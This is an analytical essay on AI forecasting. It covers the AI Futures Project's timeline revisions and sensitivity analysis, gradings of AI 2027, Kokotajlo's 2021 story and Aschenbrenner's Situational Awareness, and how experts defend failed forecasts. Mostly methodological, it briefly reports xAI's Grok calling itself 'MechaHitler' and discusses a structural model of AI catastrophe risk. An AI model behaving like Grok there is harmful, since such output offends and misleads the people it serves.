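The April revision shows how much the influential inputs can affect a forecast in practice. It brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward to mid 2028 and Lifland's to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project attributes the change largely to faster growth in METR's measurements, including results from three new AI systems. Both men lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

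Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone would make his forecast about six months earlier. The change was a judgement about what a time horizon means, and he could not have determined by measurement whether one year or three was right.

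By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, because the required horizon was unclear and people still disagreed about the curve. It therefore added two other ways to estimate when AI would reach the milestone, and each forecaster weighted the three methods differently.

The method they preferred uses the coding speedup, which is how much faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. This is larger than the AI research speedup, since research also depends on experiments. In a simplified version, the part of the speedup above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20:

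Months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives a date in the first half of 2028. Each row below changes one of his estimates to another figure the group considered:

| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current speedup is 1.04 | 44 |
| Current speedup is 4 | 13 |
| The part above 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An Automated Coder needs a speedup of 32 | 25 |

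The required speedup now makes little difference. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas raising a required time horizon from 1 year to 125 would add 28 months at a steady four months per doubling. The disagreement is now about the current speedup, which people can at least try to measure, though their results so far differ widely. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thinks underestimated the effect. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but they were probably too optimistic.

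The other new method extends the relationship between AI ability and the leading AI company's revenue. Forecasters then guess how much revenue the company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, with central estimates of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

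Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved only slightly earlier in August, staying close to mid 2028 and mid 2030 respectively. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He thought the 70% and nearly 90% he got from the model were too confident.

### What agreement between methods shows

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs for each method before seeing the resulting dates. The agreement is useful evidence against errors that affect only one method. For example, if METR's tasks were unlike real programming, the time-horizon date would be wrong, but there would be no particular reason for the revenue date to be wrong by the same amount.

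Agreement between the three methods can't rule out an error they share. All three feed into the same model, with the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research. If chip production stalled, all three dates would be too early. The trends are also connected, because better coding agents raise time horizons, speed up engineers and bring in revenue. One person also chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simplified speedup model's results before setting his inputs for that method.

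Agreement between methods can be misleading when they share errors. Suppose each of three methods has a typical error of two years that it shares with the others and a typical error of one year of its own. Any two methods will usually differ by only a year or two, but the average of all three will typically be wrong by √(4 + 1/3), or about 2.1 years, barely better than the 2.2 years for one method alone. Adding a hundred more methods of the same kind would not bring the typical error below two years.

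### Ranges, correlations and missing mechanisms

An input's importance depends on the range the analyst chooses for it. In the opening example, growth explains 71% of the variance when it is either 0.5 or 1. If the analyst is confident that growth is between 0.8 and 1 and uses those two values instead, growth explains only 23% and distance explains 76%, so the ranking reverses even though the model is the same. If the true growth rate is 2, the analysis will have drawn attention away from the assumption that was most wrong. Cotra could have made this mistake with Bio Anchors, since her range for algorithmic progress didn't include anything near the rate Epoch AI later measured.

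Ranges are hardest to choose for inputs that nobody has measured, and these inputs often have a large effect on the forecast. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model, estimates how much computing power an AI would need to write scientific text that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* found the model's dates fairly sensitive to two judgements: how much text an AI must produce before it counts as indistinguishable, and how much slower a human judge is than a perfect one at spotting the difference. Epoch AI had proposed an experiment to measure the second but hadn't run it. The interactive version also stalled when Convergence Analysis entered values far outside the original range, so outsiders could test the model only near its designers' guesses.

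Forecasters must also judge how inputs are correlated. The AI Futures Model assumes that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste probably will too, so simulations with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling of the research speedup took less time than the last, by at least as much as in the AI 2027 model. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure was 35%. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, because if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

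A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs, so it can't show the effect of a mechanism the model leaves out. Until August, the AI Futures Model assumed that AI could benefit from a better algorithm without first spending time training a new system with it. Adding the training time made takeoff somewhat slower, an effect that no change to the existing inputs would have had. The August revision also made clear that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of the forecasters had ignored the possibility that governments would slow it down, even though the documentation implied that they had allowed for it. Epoch AI similarly warns that forecasts from GATE, its model of how AI automation affects the economy, depend on the model's equations as well as its inputs. GATE assumes that only computing power and better algorithms improve AI.

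Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which mechanisms and equations belong in a model, and the way to test it is to build a different model. An entrant in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest did this for the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of six steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. The entrant, who had taught modelling in health economics, thought AI researchers argued a lot about such probabilities but hardly at all about whether multiplying them was the right approach.

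The new version kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration, using answers from a survey of people interested in AI risk. It then ran thousands of simulations. In some, researchers found a way to align AI, or a different disaster happened, before an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's structure did not include either possibility. The estimated risk from uncontrolled AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

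The lower figure also depends on structural assumptions. The new version treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the whole risk, which its author admitted was probably unrealistic. A different change to the structure could have raised the estimate. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had objected that Carlsmith's structure makes catastrophe look unlikely by requiring six things to go wrong. He proposed assuming that catastrophe happens by default and asking how many things must go right to prevent it. Soares didn't assign probabilities to those steps, so his version has no figure to compare with the 6.7%.

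## How has AI 2027 scored against events?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions up to the end of 2025, mainly to compare the scenario's pace with that of real events. They found that progress on the 15 numerical predictions ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the other predictions, which were qualitative, to be on pace.

### How a pace score works

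A pace score of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means that they moved half as fast. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a score between 33% and 50%, and the authors calculated 44%.

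| Item | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | One of two curves | Steady growth on METR's tasks | 104% or 66% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
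| Computing power | Rapid growth, including larger training runs | Rapid growth, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |
| AI research speedup | A steady rise during 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 17% |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The scenario had the best score rising by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5, about a fifth as much. The result depends on the meaning of "mid-2025". In a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, Lifland said he had meant the end of August, but admitted that he had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

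Grading at the end of the year would have given a higher pace, nearly 40% of the scenario's and about twice the August figure. The best score by then was 81%. If the scenario's path was a straight line from April to the end of August, it reached 81% after about three and a half months, while actual progress took up to nine.

Epoch AI judged a similar miss less harshly. Survey respondents had predicted a score of 88% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI called that fairly close. The AI 2027 team called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a forecast can be off by only seven points and still be many months early.

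The time-horizon score depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The time horizons METR measured grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph that the AI 2027 website showed readers. The model is the better record of what the authors believed.

This choice will matter more for the next grading. The same typical run reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A path of the same speed that the authors built by hand in the newer AI Futures Model reaches about a year, roughly seventeen times as long. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October he still thought that looked about right. Six hours is a twentieth of three working weeks, so an item that was on pace in February could end the year far behind. Some of the gap may come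 from the measurements, which get harder to make as AI improves.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, proposes replacing such benchmarks with records of real work. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's AI could complete inside the company at 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but it avoids a weakness of METR's tasks, which are tidier than most jobs.

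### From fifteen items to one number

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Without this grouping, the fifteen predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The main reason for the difference is that seven of the fifteen concern computing power. Suppose those seven averaged exactly 100%. The other eight must then have averaged about 53%:

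(7 × 100% + 8 × 53%) / 15 ≈ 75%

If computing power counted for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half, the same scores would give 62%.

The authors preferred the lower figure because they are more unsure about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce than about computing power itself, and they can track capability directly. That's a good reason, but it also suggests giving extra weight to whatever matters most to the forecast, which they didn't do.

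Steve Newman, whose list of requirements for a short timeline appeared earlier, argued that the AI research speedup was the most important part of the forecast and pointed to its score of 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the number was misleading because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting point but still graded later progress against the old estimate. They lowered it because a METR trial, released after AI 2027 came out, found that open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

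Revising a forecast's starting value can greatly change its score. Suppose a scenario has the speedup rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, but its authors later decide that the true starting value was 1.0 and that it has since reached 1.25. The speedup has made 83% of the predicted gain of 0.3 if measured from the revised starting value, but only 17% if measured from the original one.

Newman corrected his article. He still had a point, because the date depends on the level of the speedup as well as its growth. If AI was helping researchers less in 2025 than the authors thought, it had further to go before it could drive progress by itself. Lifland agreed that this was a relevant change of mind.

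The score for the speedup is also the least certain of the fifteen, because the speedup was the authors' best guess from a few studies and surveys, not a published figure like a benchmark result or a company's reported revenue. In one survey, the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 2. The authors thought this implied a much smaller speedup for AI research as a whole.

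### The predictions without numbers

AI 2027 expected companies to advertise AI agents as personal assistants in 2025, but few people to use them. Its authors count this as correct. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, its announcement showed the agent booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. Specialised coding agents did much better, as the scenario had predicted. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. The scenario also expected people to instruct these agents through workplace chat programs, but this didn't become especially common.

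Some of these predictions were easy. AI 2027 describes AI companies writing a document of goals and rules and training their models to follow it. Companies were already doing this in April 2025, as the authors acknowledge, so the prediction is little evidence of foresight.

Other predictions held up only if graded generously. The authors judged that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their safety classifications. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the stricter level. The authors were unsure about a prediction that AI systems would no longer behave as outrageously as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them to. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly prompted by users and partly on its own.

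The clearest miss was the size of the leading company's lead. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at no more than two months. A reader pointed out that companies were also releasing their best models soon after building them, whereas in the scenario they keep them private for longer. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to include this in the grading.

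A count of correct predictions gives a prediction about the size of OpenBrain's lead no more weight than one about an advertisement for a personal assistant, even though the lead affects how much time OpenBrain has to slow down.

### Turning the pace into dates

The authors used their 65% to produce new dates for the takeoff, which in AI 2027 lasts for the whole of 2027. It starts about 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends about 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation with the other possible scores gives quite different dates:

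| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

So the grader's choice of average can move the start of the takeoff by a year.

The calculation assumes that events will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace for years. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this because they expected growth in training compute and AI companies' research staff to slow. To account for the slowdown, they adjusted the AI Futures Model until it reproduced the stretched dates without any slowdown, then added the slowdown back in. This moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

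The calculation also lengthens the takeoff itself from 12 months to about 18, which is harder to justify. A slow year for benchmarks and valuations may suggest that the takeoff will start late, but it is weak evidence of how quickly AI can improve itself once it has taken over the research. Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time had the takeoff starting in 2029, later than the adjusted dates, but lasting only about a year.

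*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated in August that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, a higher figure than in the previous assessment. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February, and Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up.

### What outside graders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, one of the first outside assessments, was written in autumn 2025. It put progress about one month behind the scenario and called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated". One reader pointed out that August was less than five months after publication, so a one-month delay was already a slowdown of around 20%. The reader added that predicting the next few months is not very impressive.

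The most systematic outside grader works on AI adoption in Hamburg and has followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year. In April 2026 the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Excluding the nine predictions that nobody could test yet raises the share to 61%, and excluding the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. The tracker's maintainer thinks most of the capability predictions are running late, but only four of the 53 are labelled "behind". The share therefore depends heavily on how many late predictions are labelled "emerging".

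The maintainer finds that risks have arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in April 2026. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically to do this, and the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also uses Mythos as an example. FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed the most cautious numbers to the original timeline forecast, compares it with Agent-1, the model in the story that becomes good at hacking because it has learned to code. The story describes this in late 2025, which would make Mythos a few months late. The tracker's maintainer compares Mythos with Agent-2, which appears in early 2027, and so counts it as about a year early. Both comparisons are defensible, because Mythos's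 hacking ability has the same cause as Agent-1's but is closer in strength to Agent-2's.

FutureSearch found other parallels in politics. In AI 2027, the US Defense Department starts hiring the leading AI company directly in early 2026, and by May 2027 "AI safety sympathizers" are losing their jobs there. In reality, the department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the department's terms, the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge later blocked the move. As in the story, the government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry.

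These matches are striking but loose, and FutureSearch picked them out after the events. In the story, individuals lose their jobs at a company that gets on well with the government, whereas the real dispute was between the government and a whole company. FutureSearch admits that a story's accuracy is hard to measure and doesn't give a score. The review also notes that there had been little public sign of China playing the major part it has in AI 2027.

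After these events, FutureSearch's author moved the forecast for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031, which seems about right. FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. A dispute over a military contract shows that governments will get involved, but their involvement could slow AI down as easily as speed it up.

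### How other forecasters did

The 65% pace is hard to judge without comparing AI 2027 with other forecasts. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Most had underestimated the pace of progress, so AI 2027 was unusual in overestimating it.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026.

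Company leaders came closer. Todd suggests that anyone who took their predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done well, which means events took one to three times as long as the leaders expected. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long, so Todd reasonably calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But AI 2027's authors estimated that pace themselves, so his verdict isn't independent of theirs.

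Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The February grading had used OpenAI's revenue because OpenAI was then the largest. Using whichever company is largest is fair because the scenario needs only one company to grow quickly, but it favors the scenario because graders can choose the company after seeing the results.

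### Does the score test the feedback loop?

Most of the AI 2027 predictions that its authors graded in February concern 2025, when humans still do most of the AI research in the scenario. The scenario's research speedup reaches only 1.9x by the end of 2026 and first reaches 5x in March 2027. A forecaster who expected steady progress with no feedback loop could have made much the same predictions about chips, revenue and benchmarks for 2025.

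The score is therefore weak evidence about the loop. Suppose the chance of reaching at least 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 was 60% if the loop is real and 50% if it isn't. Someone who initially thought the loop was 50% likely to be real should then raise that only to about 55%. The score is better evidence about assumptions that do make a difference in 2025, such as whether investors would keep paying for larger data centres.

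Newman argued that people who expect explosive progress and those who expect slower, messier progress would hardly disagree about anything before very capable AI arrives. Lifland thought there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that people would have to look for it and interpret it carefully. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point. Even so, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to be hard, at the end of 2026, to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

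Two parts of the February grading concern the loop more directly, and both were unfavourable to AI 2027 at the time. One is the research speedup. The other is a remark that AI was helping a great deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research, where most of the scenario's later acceleration has to come from. The speedup has since changed most, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

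## When is "wrong in detail, right in substance" a fair verdict?

The verdict "wrong in detail, right in substance" is fair only if the grader can say which claims were the substance and what would have shown them to be false. Graders of AI forecasts often can't, because the forecaster never said which claims mattered most.

The best-known verdict of this kind concerns *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a forecast Kokotajlo made long before AI 2027. It tells the story of AI from 2022 to 2026, with each year written on the assumption that the previous years had happened as described. His stated aim was to make the story as realistic as he could, though the fuller title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, suggests a central estimate.

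In April 2025 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda never came. Alexander had helped write AI 2027 and was introducing it at the time, so he had a reason to be generous. Still, Kokotajlo wrote his story more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and other graders have been impressed too.

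One of them went through the years 2022 to 2024 line by line. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions and graded them mostly by intuition, in about an hour:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader also scored each prediction for difficulty, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something no trend pointed to. All seven wrong predictions scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors came from making risky predictions. His technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society.

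### What would have made Alexander wrong?

Just over half of the 35 predictions were right, far short of "all". Alexander's praise makes sense only if some predictions were the substance of the forecast and the rest were details.

Kokotajlo has since suggested which ones in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He described the forecast as a series of transitions in which AI would go from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing before it answers, and then to acting as an agent. He said he had predicted all of these and roughly when they would happen. This part of the forecast is a good candidate for the substance because it could easily have been wrong. If chatbots in 2026 still couldn't use a computer or work through a problem in steps, nobody could say he had been right overall.

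But he gave this list five years after the forecast. Much of the story for 2024 to 2026 is about politics: AI-written propaganda, AI censorship, and an internet that splits into ideological camps with separate technology. Someone who read it in 2021 to learn how AI would affect public debate could reasonably have taken the politics to be the substance, and would now call the forecast a failure.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he would have said "I called it" if the division between the social networks X and Bluesky had gone further. Collier doubted that this would have been enough, because in Kokotajlo's story AI causes the split, whereas real users changed networks for other reasons. Kokotajlo also thought it possible that AI propaganda is as widespread as he predicted and that nobody has noticed, since the people who run bots don't publish their results, but he agreed that he had probably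 just been wrong. A reader of the interview disagreed, arguing that the prediction had come true in the form of chatbots that flatter their users and recommendation systems that steer them. That is a different prediction, and it would probably have held in any year since 2021.

The forecast of AI agents was right for the wrong reason. Kokotajlo expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and thought the skills would carry over. Companies instead used training exercises in mathematics, programming and web research. The training method is a detail if the question is when useful assistants would arrive, but it matters much more if the question is what they would be good at, since AI has improved fastest on the kinds of task that companies train it on.

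His prediction about chip factories was too vague to grade properly, as he admits. He wrote that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built lots of new factories. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three of them could make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

Collier asked how much this record should make people trust AI 2027. Kokotajlo thought it should to some extent, but pointed out that AI 2027 depends on more transitions than the earlier story did, including new kinds of AI architecture and an intelligence explosion.

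### Three gradings of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives numbers as well as a story, which should make it easier to grade. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. He also expected a gain from "unhobbling", or giving a model the training and tools to use abilities it already has.

In June 2025, a year after publication, Nathan Delisle checked each of these drivers separately and found that the overall pace was roughly as predicted. xAI's Grok 3 used more computing power than Aschenbrenner had projected, while the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models used less.

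The check on algorithms was weaker. Delisle multiplied the savings reported for three kinds of improvement and got a total of 3.5 to 10 times. He spread this over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. But his starting point, GPT-4, was 27 months old by then, and over 27 months the savings come to only 0.24 to 0.44 a year, less than Aschenbrenner predicted. One reader also warned that the large savings claimed for new training methods often disappear in big training runs.

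Delisle's final range for algorithms was 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Over the four years from GPT-4 to 2027, that means anything from a 6-fold to a 1,600-fold improvement, so almost any plausible result would have counted as support. Epoch AI's measurement of about threefold a year is better evidence. That is 0.48 orders of magnitude, very close to Aschenbrenner's figure.

Jamie Harris published a broader grading in March 2026. Claude did most of the analysis, Google's Gemini criticised it twice, and Harris supplied the prompts and the framing. The grading listed revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the most generous figure available was $60 billion. A commenter replied that this wasn't bad, especially as it wasn't yet April.

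The commenter had a point. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, so reaching $100 billion at the end of June meant having about $71 billion at the end of March. At that rate of growth, $60 billion is only about six weeks behind. By July, Todd counted $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The result looks much worse if only one AI company counts, since OpenAI's $25 billion that spring was two doublings short of the target.

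The third grading is a scorecard from June 2026, which its author keeps up to date:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms keep growing at the predicted rates | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
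| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early to grade |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early to grade |

Three out of four graded predictions are on track, but they are mostly the trends at the start of Aschenbrenner's argument. His conclusions are in the last four rows. A reader who took the score as support for AGI by 2027 would be assuming what Aschenbrenner was trying to prove, that growth in computing power leads to an AI that can do research.

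The three gradings also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent gradings would be. The scorecard takes its evidence on the pace of growth from Delisle's audit, and Claude helped substantially with both the scorecard and Harris's analysis.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a longer assessment, found the same divide between technical and social forecasts as in Kokotajlo's record. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would improve by thinking for longer before answering, a few months before OpenAI released a model that did so, and he was early to say that electricity would limit data centre construction. His political forecasts mostly haven't come true. AI companies haven't merged into a national project, Congress hasn't provided trillions of dollars, and the government has loosened export controls that he expected it to tighten. Some of his deadlines run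 to 2028 or later, so these results are provisional.

### Is the scorecard's one "wrong" fair?

The failed prediction is about open models, whose weights anyone can download. When the scorecard came out, two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were three to six months behind the best closed models and far cheaper to use.

Aschenbrenner's prediction could mean only that the very best models would stay closed, which they have. It could also mean that secrecy would stop rivals from catching up. The grader chose this broader reading, partly because a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it that way and partly because the policies the essay recommends depend on it. Guarding a model's weights like a state secret achieves much less if a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

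A commenter objected that this was a miss but not a clear one, because open models were still far behind and investors putting large sums into closed ones evidently expected a lasting advantage. The grader replied that the investment shows only that closed companies get there first, while Aschenbrenner's prediction required that others be unable to follow. The grader accepted that the prediction about open models fading could be wrong while the one about a lasting advantage was still undecided.

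It seems right to judge the fate of open models separately from the value of secrecy. Open models clearly haven't faded, but how much a few months' lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. During an intelligence explosion like the one in AI 2027, such a lead could equal years of ordinary research, but at today's pace it is little more than a few months of progress. The verdict on secrecy therefore depends on Aschenbrenner's assumption of an intelligence explosion, which the scorecard lists as too early to grade.

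A commenter on Harris's grading thought the real core was the arms race between the United States and China. The commenter saw no sign of one, arguing that Chinese companies were mostly copying American models, their chips were years behind, and they hadn't stolen any weights. In a reply that Harris posted, Claude mentioned $2.5 billion of chip smuggling and a man convicted in January 2026 of stealing Google's chip secrets, but conceded that the answer depended on what counts as an arms race. Another commenter found Chinese companies more competitive than in 2024 but saw little sign of a huge national effort. Harris agreed that the grading had underemphasised China and added a section on it.

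Under RAND's test, an arms race is a core assumption of Aschenbrenner's case for a government project but not of his timeline. Without a race, the project would lose most of its urgency, but AI could still do a researcher's job by 2027. The commenter and the scorecard's author could both be right about which assumptions are core, because they are grading different conclusions.

### How experts defend a failed forecast

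A sympathetic grader can always find some reading on which the forecaster was right. Aschenbrenner told an interviewer that "we'll all be in a bunker", meaning that the state would take over AI research. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this "correct in spirit and wrong in form", citing Anthropic's defence contract and the government's approval of Claude for classified networks. But the contract better fits a prediction that AI companies would stay private and sell to the military. Evidence that fits a rival forecast at least as well can't show that Aschenbrenner's was right in spirit.

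In studies published in 1998 and 1999, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for predictions and their confidence in them, then surveyed them again after the events. Most of those who had been wrong didn't seriously change their minds. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say that they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Experts who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said that it would have continued if not for the unusual leadership of de Klerk and Mandela.

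Tetlock identified five such defences. The right-hand column gives an invented equivalent for AI:

| Defence | What a defender of an AI forecast might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast never held | "It assumed that governments wouldn't interfere" |
| Something unexpected got in the way | "Nobody could have foreseen the war" |
| It almost happened | "One more breakthrough would have done it" |
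| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming, just a few years later" |
| Nobody can predict such things | "It was only ever a scenario" |

He also measured the experts' "need for closure", a tendency to settle on an explanation quickly and hold on to it. The experts rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently". They also wrote a short answer about whether the twentieth century had to be so violent, and two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study scored it for complexity. Experts with a high need for closure used the defences most, as did those who had initially been most confident. The experts who defended themselves most strongly tended to keep their original confidence.

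Tetlock warned against treating every defence as an excuse, because any of them can be true. For example, the AI Futures Project has already said its forecasts leave out government slowdowns, so if one happens, the group can fairly say its condition didn't hold. A forecaster who mentions such a condition only after a miss has a much weaker case.

The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing can't work for a timeline, because a timeline is a prediction of the date. It can work for other conclusions, such as AI 2027's fast takeoff, which could still happen even if it started years late.

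Tetlock found that experts welcomed the idea that history had almost gone their way, but resisted the idea that one of their favourite theories had almost failed. A fair grader who gives a failed prediction credit for being almost right should also mark down a successful one that was almost wrong. Kokotajlo did this to some extent when he told Collier that he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

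### The hard core and the protective belt

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory from an awkward result. He described a research programme as a hard core of theories that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit.

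Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. By this standard, changing a detail of a forecast after a miss is legitimate if the revised forecast then gets something new right.

The AI Futures Project has a mixed record by this standard. It kept its core claim that AI will speed up AI research, but revised the model built around that claim several times. Its November 2026 estimate of the research speedup was higher than was likely under even the most aggressive version of the revised model. The estimate supports the core claim but counts against the revised model, which had predicted slower progress.

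Scientists agree to shield Lakatos's hard core, unlike a core assumption in RAND's sense, which planners identify so that they can watch for its failure. Someone who has to decide what to do about AI also needs a date for abandoning a failing programme. Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes doesn't provide one, because he allowed that a degenerating programme might recover later.

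### Fixing the core and the criteria in advance

The simplest protection is for forecasters to name their core assumptions when they publish. Kokotajlo could have written in 2021 that the move from chatbots to agents was a core assumption and that the divided internet was a guess. Graders would then have had much less freedom to choose which predictions counted as the substance, and his success would have been more convincing.

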